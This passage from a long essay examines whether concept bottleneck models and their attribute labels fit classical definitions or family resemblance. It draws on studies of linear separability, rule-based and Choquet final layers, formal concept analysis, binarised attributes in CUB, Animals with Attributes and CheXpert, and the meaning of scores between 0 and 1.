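Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, reviewed the conflicting results and found that, when features had only two values, nearly all studies showed either no difference or an advantage for categories that were not linearly separable. The few studies that found an advantage for linearly separable categories used continuously varying features and had not controlled for other differences in difficulty.

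For two-valued features, Rosedahl and Ashby favour an explanation by the psychologist Jacob Feldman. He measured the complexity of a category by the length of the shortest rule that describes it using "and", "or" and "not", so "large and red" has a complexity of 2. This measure accounted well for how hard people found 41 different category structures. It also fits a 2019 replication of one of the 1981 experiments. In that replication, people learned categories that were not linearly separable, which had a complexity of 5, more easily than linearly separable ones, which had a complexity of 8.

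Three category structures from a classic set of experiments support the same conclusion. All three have a complexity of 6, but only one is linearly separable. People's error rate was 6.5% on that structure, compared with 6.1% and 7.5% on the other two.

To test continuous features, Rosedahl and Ashby ran their own experiment with 120 students, who sorted striped discs that differed in the width and angle of the stripes. Some students learned categories with a straight boundary and others learned ones with a curved boundary. Rosedahl and Ashby matched the two sets of categories as closely as possible for difficulty in other respects. The shape of the boundary had no effect.

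People can therefore learn categories that a single weighted sum cannot represent, often without extra difficulty, so a linear final layer is more restricted than a human learner in this respect. The result does not favour definitions over resemblance, though, because only some theories based on similarity predict a linear constraint. Prototype theories that add up features do, but people might instead compare a new item with particular items they remember. A bird with neither attribute could then resemble a remembered female, while a bird with both resembles a remembered male. Short rules containing "or" are not classical definitions either.

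### A list of profiles

There is a sense in which every final layer with hard scores gives each category an exact condition. Call a complete list of attribute values, such as 1, 0, 1, 1, a profile. With k attributes there are 2ᵏ profiles. A deterministic final layer always gives the same profile the same category, so we can collect all the profiles that it assigns to "American crow" and label them P₁ to Pₙ. Then

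the model outputs "American crow" if and only if the profile is P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ.

This is true of a linear layer, a neural network or a set of rules. Each profile is a conjunction of present and absent attributes, so the whole condition is a disjunction of conjunctions. For example, "any three of four" is a list of five profiles, one with all four attributes and four with exactly one missing.

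Sometimes the list reduces to a single conjunction. If it contains exactly the profiles with a black wing and a black bill, the condition is "black wing and black bill". But few of the possible lists reduce this way. Four attributes have 16 profiles, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to choose which profiles belong to a category. A conjunction can require each attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so only 3⁴ = 81 of those choices are conjunctions. A single weighted sum with a threshold can produce 1,882 of the 65,536, and a network with enough hidden units can produce all of them.

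So a hard bottleneck model does have a necessary and sufficient condition for assigning each category, but that condition need not be a definition in the classical sense. It exists because there are finitely many profiles and the final layer is deterministic. Like the exact list of games, it would exist even if the categories were random collections of photographs. It also describes the model's answers rather than the birds, since an American crow that the model misclassifies is still a crow even though it fails the condition.

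The condition also applies to far more profiles than the dataset contains. The 112 bird attributes allow about 5 × 10³³ profiles, and nearly all of them, such as a bird with every bill shape at once, will never occur. Two final layers can classify every photograph the same way and still classify most other profiles differently. A layer that memorised the training profiles would have no basis for classifying a bird with an unfamiliar profile, whereas a linear layer can classify it by how well its attributes fit each species overall.

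### The assumption that the attributes suffice

What all these final layers have in common is that they receive nothing except the attribute scores. De Santis and colleagues write the standard model as

p(y, c | x) = p(y | c) p(c | x)

where x is the image, c the attributes and y the category. The rules of probability alone would give p(y | c, x) for the first factor on the right, the probability of the category given both the attributes and the image. The model drops x from that factor. It therefore assumes that once the attributes are known, the image says nothing more about the category, so two items with the same profile must get the same answer. If the final layer outputs probabilities instead of a single category, they must get the same probabilities.

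Classical theorists who think the listed attributes define the categories must accept this assumption, but one can accept it without accepting definitions. A prototype theorist who compares items using only the listed attributes must also treat identical profiles alike, and so must someone who thinks that having any three of four listed attributes makes something a member of a species. The assumption is about whether the list contains enough information, and definitions are only one way of using that information.

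De Santis and colleagues tested a design that relaxes it. They replaced the single final layer with several "experts", each of which computes the category from the attributes in its own way. A separate network, the selector, selects an expert based on the image. Two photographs with the same profile can then go to different experts and receive different categories.

The clearest result came from a dataset of 50 kinds of animal. When the researchers kept only nine of its 85 attributes, such as "black", "paws" and "fierce", one linear expert identified 74.2% of the animals. Two linear experts identified 97.3%, almost as many as an ordinary network without a bottleneck (97.6%). With all 85 attributes, one expert reached 97.6%, and adding a second brought no improvement. The nine attributes evidently were not enough, and the selector supplied much of the missing information.

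With two experts, the selector in effect adds an unnamed tenth attribute with two values. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box, so a person can inspect both sets of weights but not the reason for choosing between them. Like leakage, the selector lets the category depend on something other than the named attributes, although in leakage the attribute scores themselves carry the extra information.

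A second expert raised accuracy from 54.6% to 68.4% with a reduced set of bird attributes, but only from 68.6% to 70.0% with the full set. An ordinary network reached about 81% in both cases. In the full set, the correct class-level labels are enough to identify every species, so insufficient labels do not explain the gap there. The final layer has to work with predicted attributes, and after a hard threshold turns each prediction into a 0 or a 1, the image may still contain information that would correct the mistakes.

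### Weights against 199 rivals

Even when a linear layer works well, its weights do not describe what a species is. The model compares each species with 199 others, so only the differences between their scores matter. Adding 5 to the weight for "black wing" in all 200 species would raise every score for a black-winged bird by 5, but it would not change the prediction or the probabilities usually computed from the scores with softmax. A penalty on large weights can make training settle on particular values, but these still reflect what helps to tell the species apart.

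An attribute shared by all the species is therefore useless to the final layer, even if it is essential. On the classical theory, the definition of a crow includes the features that make it a bird, such as being animate and having feathers. But giving "has feathers" any weight doesn't help a classifier trained only on birds. Such a classifier also can't output "none of these", even for a photograph of a teapot, because some species always has the highest score. Definitions allow that result, since an object may satisfy none of them.

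The weights also depend on which other species are in the dataset. If the model had to distinguish American crows only from crested auklets, bill colour might be enough. If ravens, which are also black all over, were added, the model would need other attributes, even though crows had not changed.

One set of weights that De Santis and colleagues report for the nine-attribute animal task illustrates the problem. The table rounds their numbers and leaves out "stripes", "hairless" and "flippers", which have negative weights for all three animals.

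| | Squirrel | Deer | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| bias | 0.46 | 4.02 | −3.53 |
| black | −8.37 | −5.52 | 3.59 |
| grey | 4.45 | −2.84 | 0.40 |
| paws | 1.88 | −2.79 | 6.42 |
| plains | −3.83 | 4.25 | 2.54 |
| fierce | −4.67 | −2.66 | −6.10 |
| solitary | 2.33 | −3.79 | −8.13 |

Of these three animals, deer has the highest score when none of the nine attributes is present, because of its large bias. The only attribute that raises its score is living on plains. This scoring may be a good way to tell deer from the other 49 animals, but it is a poor account of what makes something a deer.

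A grey, solitary animal with paws scores about 9.1 as a squirrel and below −4 as a deer or a rabbit. If the same animal is black, it scores −3.7 as a squirrel, −8.1 as a deer and −1.6 as a rabbit, so rabbit scores highest of the three. Some squirrels are black, however, and the large negative weight reflects a regularity in the labels that helps with most squirrels but fails for black ones.

Human concepts also show some dependence on rival categories. In Rosch and Mervis's experiments with letter strings, people judged members of a category more typical when they had less in common with other categories. But this effect on typicality does not make contrast part of what defines the category.

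In *Can Abstract Categories Be Represented by Shared Features in Concept Bottleneck Models?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a bottleneck model to sort 12 narrower ImageNet classes into four basic-level categories, which are everyday categories such as "chair" or "car". The model did not need hand-labelled attributes and achieved high accuracy. They conclude that abstract categorisation can emerge from shared features.

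The result fits definitions and family resemblance equally well, because features that most members share would be enough to separate four categories. Basic-level categories are also a favourable case, since their members share many more attributes than members of broad categories such as "furniture". A test with furniture, including carpets and telephones, would reveal more about categories that seem to lack common features.

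### Rules in place of weights

The final layer of CMR, a model Debot and colleagues introduced in 2024, consists of logical rules that have the form of classical definitions. Each rule can require an attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or leave it out. CMR can learn several rules for a category and choose among them based on the image. In an earlier model, DCR, the rule is different for each image, so a species has no fixed rule.

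De Santis and colleagues compared both models with other final layers:

| Final layer | Birds, 112 attributes | Birds, reduced set | 50 animals, 85 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMR with one expert | 0.5% | 53.5% | 95.3% |
| CMR with two experts | 0.5% | 61.0% | 96.4% |
| DCR | 19.8% | 61.5% | 26.0% |
| linear | 68.6% | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| small neural network | 70.4% | 56.1% | 97.5% |
| ordinary network, no bottleneck | 81.7% | 81.3% | 97.6% |

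CMR did no better than guessing on the full set of bird attributes. On the reduced set, CMR with one expert was almost as accurate as the linear layer.

De Santis and colleagues suggest that long conjunctions are too brittle, because one wrong attribute makes the whole rule fail. Suppose a model predicts each attribute with 97% accuracy, as the 2020 models did, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that all 112 attributes are right is 0.97¹¹² ≈ 0.03, and for a rule with only 20 attributes it is about 0.54. Mistakes affect the nearest-list method much less, since the average photograph would have only three or four and the right species would usually still be the closest.

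To test the explanation, the researchers trained the models on random subsets of the attributes. As the number of attributes grew, the rule-based models became less accurate and the linear ones more accurate. This supports the explanation, though the researchers still call it a hypothesis.

Brittleness probably does not fully explain CMR's near-chance result. CMR did well on the animals with 85 attributes, so a long list does not always make it fail. Even 3% would be six times better than guessing, and real mistakes tend to occur together, which leaves more photographs with no mistakes. CMR can also ignore attributes that it often gets wrong. De Santis and colleagues used their own implementation of each model, and the near-chance result may partly reflect difficulty in learning the rules.

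Each species' list of 112 attribute values is still a perfect conjunctive rule for the class-level labels, so the low score, whatever its cause, is not evidence that the species lack definitions. The list may still be useless for recognising birds from imperfect attribute predictions, which would make it, in the psychologists' terms, a good core but a bad identification procedure.

### Concepts as pairs of objects and attributes

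Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, comes even closer to the classical theory. It starts from a table of objects and binary attributes. A formal concept is a pair (A, B), where B is the set of all attributes shared by the objects in A, and A is the set of all objects that have every attribute in B. Otsuka points out that B therefore gives necessary and sufficient conditions for belonging to A.

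Chess and tennis are the only games in the earlier table that can be won or lost and have an opponent, so the pair ({chess, tennis}, {can be won or lost, has an opponent}) is a formal concept. All five games together share none of the four attributes, so the corresponding B is empty. Everything satisfies an empty list of conditions, so if the lawsuit is added to the table, any formal concept that includes all five games also includes the lawsuit, and no formal concept contains exactly the five games.

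Formal concepts form a hierarchy called a lattice, in which more general concepts have more objects and fewer attributes. In an example from *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026), dogs, cats and tigers share the attributes "animal" and "vertebrate", and the narrower group of cats and tigers also shares "feline".

They use the lattice to train a neural network at several depths. Early layers learn general attributes and broad groups of categories, and later layers learn more specific ones. For example, whiskers and fur might narrow the options to cat, dog, lion and tiger, and "domesticated" might then narrow them to cat and dog.

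The definitions in the lattice guide training but do not determine the final classification. The last classifier learns from the correct categories in the usual way, so it can still use weights under which no attribute is necessary. The groups that the earlier layers learn are not always formal concepts either. For a cat, the training target at a given level is the union of all the formal concepts at that level that contain "cat". If the formal concepts are {dog, cat}, {cat, tiger} and {tiger, zebra}, the target is {dog, cat, tiger}. The dog and the tiger are included because each shares a formal concept with the cat, so the group is more like a family resemblance centred on the cat than a set with a shared definition.

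The objects in the lattice are also whole categories, not individual images. The table has one row for "cat", so it leaves out any variation among cats, much as the class-level labels leave out white-bellied black terns. Otsuka mentions a related criticism of the view that necessary and sufficient conditions define a concept, namely that variation is the rule among biological species. Someone also has to decide which attributes go into the table, and getting such knowledge from experts was a major obstacle for early AI systems.

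### Attributes that interact

A different way to go beyond a weighted sum is to let the effect of one attribute depend on another. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, do this with Choquet integrals, which come from the theory of decisions with several criteria. Their version considers attributes singly and in pairs. For two scores u and v between 0 and 1, it is

C(u, v) = αu + βv + γ min(u, v) + δ max(u, v)

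where the four weights are never negative and add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both scores are high, so it acts as a soft "and". The maximum is high if either score is, so it acts as a soft "or".

Suppose u is "black wing" and v is "black bill", and each has a weight of 0.2 on its own. If the remaining 0.6 is placed on the minimum of u and v, a bird with one attribute scores 0.2 and a bird with both scores 1. A threshold of 0.5 would then make both attributes necessary. If the 0.6 is placed on the maximum instead, a bird with one attribute scores 0.8, so neither is necessary. Training can produce any mixture of the two, so the same formula covers definitions, disjunctions and many cases in between.

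Because no weight is negative, raising an attribute score can never lower a category's score. An orange bill can count in favour of a crested auklet, but it cannot count directly against a crow, as it did in the invented example with four attributes. The layer can express a requirement such as "no white eyes" only if the attribute list includes the absence of white eyes.

"Both or neither" is also impossible to represent. If all the scores are 0, every category gets 0, and if they are all 1, every category gets 1, so all the categories would tie for a bird with neither attribute and for a bird with both. This kind of interaction can only add support, so interaction alone is not enough to represent every category.

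Kazmierczak and colleagues did not design the system to find definitions. Its attribute scores come from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and these scores often rise and fall together. For instance, the "tail" score can be high for a photograph that shows only the cat's face. A first set of Choquet integrals merges related attributes into a few groups, and a second set computes the category from the groups. On CUB, with 226 attributes merged into eight groups, the model identified 34.2% of the birds, compared with 35.8% for the best competing method under the same limit. These figures are not comparable with the linear layer's 68.6%, because that layer used 112 attributes learned from human labels and did not have to compress them into eight numbers.

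## What is lost when a graded attribute is labelled present or absent?

Bill length and wing colour vary by degrees, but most datasets for concept bottleneck models record such attributes as 1 or 0. A final layer can combine these values in any way, but it cannot recover differences that the labels omit. How much this matters depends on how many birds fall near the cut-off and why a label was in doubt.

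### A cut-off for long bills

Suppose that researchers want a yes-or-no attribute "long bill". They divide the length of the bill by the length of the head, call the result r, and choose a threshold t. The label a is then

a = 1 if r ≥ t, and a = 0 if r < t.

With t = 1, a bill is long if it is at least as long as the head. A bird with a ratio of 0.98 gets a 0, and a bird with a ratio of 1.02 gets a 1. If both heads are 50 millimetres long, the bills are 49 and 51 millimetres long. A third bird with the same head length and a ratio of 2.5 has a bill of 125 millimetres, yet it gets the same label as the bird with the 51-millimetre bill. The yellow-billed cuckoo is close to this threshold. The bird guide All About Birds describes its bill as "almost as long as the head".

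To see the effect on the category, suppose the final layer must choose between a long-billed species and a short-billed one. All three birds have a streaked breast, which counts in favour of the short-billed species. The margin is the long-billed species' score minus the short-billed species' score, and the model picks the long-billed species when the margin is above 0. The margin is 3a − 1.5 − 1 if the layer receives the label a, and 3(r − 1) − 1 if it receives the ratio r. The final −1 in each formula is the effect of the streaks, and all the numbers are invented.

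| Bill length ÷ head length | Label | Margin from the label | Margin from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.06 |
| 1.02 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.94 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The two versions classify the middle bird differently. With the label, its bill counts as much as the 125-millimetre bill and outweighs the streaks, so the model predicts the long-billed species. With the ratio, its bill is almost no evidence either way, so the model predicts the short-billed species from the streaks.

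The second version also has a sharp cut-off, because it must output one species or the other. That cut-off is a ratio of about 1.33 for streaked birds and 1 for birds without streaks, so it depends on the rest of the evidence, whereas the label fixes the cut-off at 1 before any other attribute counts. The label would do little harm if every bird had a ratio well below or well above 1.

Researchers sometimes choose a threshold by formula. *Make an Omelette with Breaking Eggs* (2021) converts predicted attribute probabilities into labels of 1 or 0, using the threshold that maximises the true-positive rate (the share of images with the attribute that are labelled 1) minus the false-positive rate (the share of images without it that are labelled 1). This calculation requires knowing beforehand which images have the attribute, so it can only approximate people's existing judgements of where "long"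 begins.

### Hidden, unknown or borderline

An annotator may be unsure whether to label a bird "long bill" for three different reasons. The bird may have tucked its head under a wing, the bill may be in full view but the annotator cannot estimate the ratio by eye, or the annotator may know that the ratio is exactly 0.98 and still be unsure whether to call the bill long. A second photograph would remove the first doubt, and a ruler would remove the second. No further information would remove the third, which makes the bird a borderline case that can be settled only by deciding where to set a threshold.

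According to the documentation for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, each CUB worker's entry contains a 0 or 1 for the attribute, a certainty code and the time the worker spent. The lowest code means that the part is not visible, and the others mean "guessing", "probably" and "definitely". The dataset also separately records whether each of 15 body parts is visible in the photograph.

CUB can therefore record that a part is hidden, but it has no code to distinguish ignorance from a borderline case. A worker who does not know the word "rufous" and a worker who sees a belly halfway between orange and red may both choose "probably". The second worker might instead choose "definitely" because they are sure what the colour looks like, but they would still have to decide whether to mark it as red.

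The codes also don't show which attribute was in doubt. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) points out that workers gave one certainty mark for a whole group of attributes, such as all the bill shapes. A worker might be sure that a bill is not rounded and unsure only whether it is dagger-like or pointed, but a mark of "probably" applies to all three shapes. The class-level labels that most researchers use contain no certainty codes.

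### From ratings to a binary table

Other datasets began with graded values that were later converted to present-or-absent labels. Animals with Attributes, for example, contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) took the attributes from the psychologist Daniel Osherson's table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. ISTA, the Austrian research institute that hosts the dataset, traces the table to a 1991 paper by Osherson and colleagues and to later work by Kemp and colleagues.

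The binary version of the table uses the mean rating of the whole table as the cut-off for all 85 attributes. Whether an animal counts as "big" therefore depends partly on how people rated unrelated attributes such as "stripes". If someone added many attributes with low ratings, the mean would fall, and some animals would become "big" even though their ratings for "big" had not changed.

*Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Akata, Reed et al., 2014) illustrates the loss with ratings for "big" of 2 for a rat, 10 for a monkey and 90 for a whale. The binary labels are 0, 0 and 1, so the difference in size between the rat and the monkey is lost.

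They measured how much accuracy is lost in zero-shot classification, where a system must recognise categories from descriptions alone, having seen no photographs of them. With their strongest image features, the system identified 52.0% of the animals from binary descriptions and 66.7% from graded ones. On CUB, the figures were 37.8% and 50.1%. Graded descriptions also gave better results with the two weaker kinds of image features they tried.

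Not all of this gain comes from recording degrees. For CUB, the graded value is the percentage of the time that people marked the attribute as present for a species, and Akata and colleagues turned these percentages into present or absent labels by splitting them at their mean. A value of 50% for "red breast" could mean that half the birds have red breasts, that all of them have orange-red breasts which half the people call red, or that the breast is hidden in half the photographs. The animal ratings are similarly ambiguous, since a middling rating of "black" for cats could reflect how many cats are black.

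*Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2020) found that a model performed about equally well whether it learned from graded class-level labels or from the same labels thresholded to present or absent. On familiar bird species, it predicted attributes with 86.8% accuracy after training on binary labels and 86.4% after training on graded ones. The corresponding scores for locating the relevant body parts were 52.1% and 52.8%. But the attribute test converted each predicted value to present or absent with a threshold of 0.5, so a model could not score higher by learning finer differences. The result therefore shows that binary labels are good enough for predicting binary attributes.

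### When "uncertain" becomes "absent"

CheXpert, a large public collection of chest x-rays, already records experts' doubts. It labels each x-ray as positive, negative or uncertain for 14 observations, based on the radiologist's report. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) used one observation, "No Finding", as the category and the other 13, which include fractures and an enlarged heart, as attributes. For all 14, it changed "uncertain" to 0, the same value as "negative", to simplify the task to binary classification.

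An x-ray with a possible fracture thus has the same label as one with no sign of a fracture. During training, the model loses accuracy if it gives the doubtful x-ray a high score for "fracture". A radiologist who wrote that a fracture was possible did not mean that it was absent, so the conversion changes the radiologist's answer as well as drawing an arbitrary line through a range.

Collins and colleagues tested different values for "uncertain" on the same collection. When they made corrections at test time, a value of 0 gave worse results than values above 0. They attribute this to the model's ability to tell doubtful findings from negative ones. Changing the value during training made little difference, partly because only about 5% of the annotations were uncertain. They also note that the "uncertain" label does not show whether the doubt was the radiologist's or arose when the labels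 were extracted from the report.

### Asking people for probabilities

The obvious remedy is to let annotators express their doubts more fully. Collins and colleagues did this for some of the CUB test photographs, creating a dataset called CUB-S. They recruited 89 people online and gave each of them two photographs. For all 28 attribute groups, participants selected the options that seemed plausible and dragged a bar to show how probable each one was. This produced 89 × 2 × 28 = 4,984 annotated groups. The researchers' models had repeatedly misclassified about half of the photographs.

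The answers contain distinctions that a present-or-absent label cannot record, such as 70% for one bill shape and 30% for another. They also show that participants took shortcuts. The most common values were 0 and 100, and many answers were 50, the bars' starting position. An answer of 50 might therefore mean an even split or a bar that nobody had moved. Participants also gave substantial probability to attributes outside the usual list of 112, which may therefore omit things people see in the photographs.

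Collins and colleagues checked the answers for calibration, meaning how closely people's stated confidence matched how often they were right. If someone says "90%" ten times and is right seven times, the gap is 20 percentage points. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave 0 to rare options such as purple, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people gave too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones.

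The researchers got the right answers by averaging CUB's original marks over each species, and they stress that these answers are not definitive. A participant who correctly reported white underparts on an unusual black tern would count as overconfident. Someone who gave "red" a 50 because a belly was halfway between orange and red would count as unsure, even if they had no doubt about what they saw. The bars measure how much doubt a person has, but a hidden belly, an unfamiliar colour word and an in-between colour can all produce the same 50.

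The researchers then used these probabilities as interventions. Some interventions corrected a wrong species prediction, but others made a correct prediction wrong. Even when a program used the correct species to choose the most helpful attribute group at each step, the models could exploit only some of the information. Training them on uncertain labels reduced this problem but did not remove it.

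CUB's older certainty codes were also difficult to use in interventions, because words such as "probably" had to be converted to numbers. If "probably" means 0.7, a worker who says a wing is probably blue gives "blue wing" a score of 0.7, and one who says it is probably not blue gives 0.3. Changing the assumed number sometimes altered accuracy dramatically. Spreading the uncertainty over every option in a group, instead of a few plausible ones, could also make interventions much less useful.

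In a simpler experiment, Collins and colleagues controlled the degree to which each attribute was present. They took images containing ten handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, blended every digit with an example of the opposite one, and set the attribute labels between 0 and 1 to match. The model had to count the 1s. Models trained only on clear digits benefited much less from interventions when the corrected values were even slightly uncertain. Training on blended digits helped, but too much blending made the model worse.

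The models performed poorly with graded corrections mostly because they were trained on labels of 0 and 1, so these results don't show that hard labels are better. The practical obstacle to graded labels is that people take substantially longer to give probabilities than to tick a box.

### How much harm do wrong labels do?

Forcing a doubtful case into 0 or 1 will sometimes produce a label that most people would call wrong. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wrong labels in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They flipped each attribute label in the training data with a fixed probability, then trained models with a linear final layer on CUB and on the second version of Animals with Attributes.

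| Labels flipped | Birds: attributes right | Birds: species right | Birds: species right after correcting every attribute | Animals: category right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

The bird model's attribute accuracy fell far less than its species accuracy, but at 85.4% it was below the roughly 90% that a model would score by calling every attribute absent. Koh and colleagues found that, on average, only about one attribute is present for every nine that are absent.

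The same imbalance helps explain why flipping labels does so much damage. Of 1,000 labels, about 100 would be 1 and 900 would be 0. Flipping 40% leaves 60 of the original 1s and adds 360 false ones, so 86% of the attributes marked as present are wrong. Even flipping 20% makes about 69% of them wrong. The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the attributes, by the researchers' criterion. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell to 39.6% on the affected attributes and stayed at 98.6% on the rest.

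Perfect corrections could not fully repair the damage either, because the final layer had also learned from the bad labels. For one species of sparrow, that layer gave almost no weight to some informative attributes and more weight to irrelevant ones. Mistakes by the person intervening also did more harm to models trained on flipped labels.

Random flips hit clear cases as often as borderline ones, so these figures do not measure the harm done by a threshold. A bird whose bill is 2.5 times as long as its head is as likely to lose its "long bill" label as one whose bill is 1.02 times as long. Someone who measures every bill and applies the threshold correctly makes no such mistakes. Even if the threshold is arbitrary, birds on the same side of it get the same label, and a model can learn that. Annotators who judge by eye fall somewhere in between, because they contradict one another mainly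 near the threshold. Park and colleagues' results are therefore evidence of the harm done by inconsistent labels more than by arbitrary ones.

### Grades and comparisons

A graded attribute can also be given an ordinal label, which places an item on a scale of ordered levels. CUB's group for bill length has three levels: shorter than the head, about the same, and longer. If "about the same" covers bill-to-head ratios from 0.9 to 1.1, then 0.98 and 1.02 get the same label, but 1.09 and 1.11 get different ones, and 1.2 still shares a label with 2.5. Each extra level preserves more of the variation but adds another boundary that annotators can disagree about.

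The benefit also depends on how the model receives the levels. Chauhan and colleagues converted the ten graded findings on the knee x-rays into 40 binary attributes. That total fits a system with a separate column for each of four levels:

| Level | A column for each level | "At least 1", "at least 2", "at least 3" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
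| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

With a column for each level, any two levels differ in exactly two columns, so level 0 is as far from level 1 as it is from level 3. With the "at least" columns, level 0 is closer to level 1, because levels 0 and 1 differ in one column and levels 0 and 3 differ in three. Every step still counts equally, although the step from no spurs to small ones may matter more than the next.

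Another option is to keep two values but leave intermediate cases unlabelled. *Recovering the Missing Link* (2016) did this for predicted links between attributes and unfamiliar categories. It assigned a 1 above an upper threshold and a 0 below a lower one, and ignored the attribute in between. It set the thresholds to maximise accuracy on categories held back from training. This avoids forcing doubtful cases into either value, but it discards whatever information they contained and creates two boundaries instead of one.

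Relative attributes avoid cut-offs by comparing items. Annotators say which of two photographed birds has the longer bill, and a model learns to give that bird the higher score. Such comparisons would put Akata and colleagues' animals in the right order (rat, monkey, whale), which the binary labels do not, but they would not show that the whale is much further from the monkey than the monkey is from the rat.

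Comparing every pair of CUB's 11,788 photographs would take about 69 million comparisons for each attribute. An efficient sorting method would need only about 160,000, but it relies on the answers never contradicting one another. In practice, a model can learn from a sample of pairs. Some attributes cannot be put in a clear order. If one bird has brighter colours and another has more of them, it may be unclear which is more colourful.

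Ordering birds by bill length also doesn't determine which bills count as long. Someone who wants to correct the model can no longer tick "long bill" and must compare the bird with others whose scores are known.

### Do the attributes need definitions of their own?

All these ways of labelling take the attribute itself for granted. A critic can object that if recognising a crow requires a list of features such as "black wing", recognising a black wing should require its own list, and so should each feature on that list, in an endless regress. Locke stopped the regress by leaving colours undefined, but an annotator must still answer yes or no to "black wing" for every bird. The critic concludes that the model has only moved the demand for definitions from species to attributes.

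The usual reply is that attribute predictors learn from examples, and this shows that these models don't need definitions of their attributes. Training adjusts the weights of the function g until its scores match the labels, without anyone defining "black wing" for it. The annotators didn't need a definition either. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) took its attributes from an online tool for identifying birds, and people can use such a tool without first defining "black". A yes-or-no answer for every photograph does require a boundary, but that boundary need not come from a list of necessary and jointly sufficient features.

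It also applies to species. If examples are enough to learn "black wing", they should be enough to learn "American crow", and ordinary networks do learn species that way, more accurately than most bottleneck models. Bottleneck models include attributes so that people can inspect and correct the model's reasons. This requires people to agree on when an attribute applies, but Wah and colleagues warn that attribute labels are more prone to error and subjectivity than category labels. A traditional empiricist such as Locke would have expected the simple features to be more secure than the categories.

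A model that learns from binary labels can recover some of the variation those labels remove. *Grounding Language Attributes to Objects using Bayesian Eigenobjects* (2019) describes a system that learned object attributes from binarised human labels. The system tended to be most confident about objects whose labellers had agreed, probably because similar objects then had more consistent labels. For example, if seven in ten similar orange-red bellies are labelled "red", a score of about 0.7 fits those labels best.

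This works only because the labels are inconsistent. If someone with a ruler labels every bill with a ratio of 0.98 as 0 and every bill with a ratio of 1.02 as 1, a model that can detect the difference is not trained to give either an intermediate score. Majority voting also removes the inconsistency within a species.

A model may also fail to learn the intended attribute from examples, as when the patch-based model learned to recognise wings mainly by the head. Saralajew and colleagues also cite experiments by Raman and colleagues in which covering part of a bird changed attribute accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether or not the attribute concerned that part. With class-level labels, a model learns "black wing" from photographs selected by species and then uses it to identify the species. The regress therefore starts to look circular, though it is not completely so, because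 the original votes came from workers who were asked about wings.

An explicit definition can still be useful to the person who corrects the model. The model does not need the definition, but the user needs it to apply the same cut-off as the training labels. Suppose a user looks at a bird with a bill-to-head ratio of 0.98 and changes "long bill" from 0 to 1. The correction may be reasonable by the user's own standard, but the final layer learned its weights from labels that were 1 only when the bill was at least as long as the head. In the earlier example, this change would be enough to make the layer output the long-billed species.

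## Do attribute scores between 0 and 1 capture borderline cases?

Most concept bottleneck models pass scores between 0 and 1 to the final layer, even when every label they were trained on was 0 or 1. A model may give a score of 0.6 for "red wing" to an orange-red wing, for which an annotator might have wanted to give a similar answer. But it may also give 0.6 to a clearly red wing in a blurred photograph, or to a bird whose head resembles that of a red-winged species.

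### Three meanings of 0.6

A score of 0.6 for a red wing could be a probability, meaning that the wing is either red or not and there is a 60% chance that it is red. It could be a degree of redness, on a scale from 0 for a wing that is not red at all to 1 for one that is clearly red. Or it could be a signal about the species, which the final layer has learned to associate with certain birds whatever the colour of their wings.

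Altering the photograph would help to distinguish these interpretations of the score. Suppose the wing is visible and someone replaces the bird's head with that of another species. Neither the redness of the wing nor the probability that it is red depends on the head, so a large change in the score would show that the score is a signal about the species. The test works only if the wing is visible, because when the wing is hidden, the head is legitimate evidence of whether it is red.

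Recolouring the wing in small steps from brown to red would help to show whether the score is a degree of redness or the probability that an annotator marks the wing as red. A degree should rise steadily, whereas a probability should jump from near 0 to near 1 if all annotators used the same sharp cut-off. But if annotators disagree about the shades in between, the probability also rises gradually, and this test can't distinguish the two.

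Papers differ on what a score between 0 and 1 means. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez define a soft score as the probability that a binary attribute is present, whereas Knab and colleagues also allow it to mean that the attribute is partly present. A user who sees 0.6 therefore cannot tell whether the attribute's presence is uncertain, in which case a better photograph might help, or the attribute is only partly present.

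### What binary labels teach

The usual training penalty for binary labels favours probabilities. Take 100 photographs that a model cannot tell apart, and suppose that annotators marked "red wing" in 60 of them. If the model gives them all the score p, the average penalty is

L(p) = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.6. The penalty there is about 0.67, compared with 0.98 at p = 0.9. The best score is therefore the share of such photographs labeled 1.

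That share does not necessarily measure how red the wings are. The best score is 0.6 if the 100 photographs show 60 red wings and 40 brown ones, all too blurred to tell apart, but it is also 0.6 if they show 100 orange-red wings, 60 of which the annotators labelled red.

Class-level labels change the meaning of the probability again. They depend only on the species, so the probability that the label is 1 is

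P(label = 1 | x) = Σ P(s | x) · v(s)

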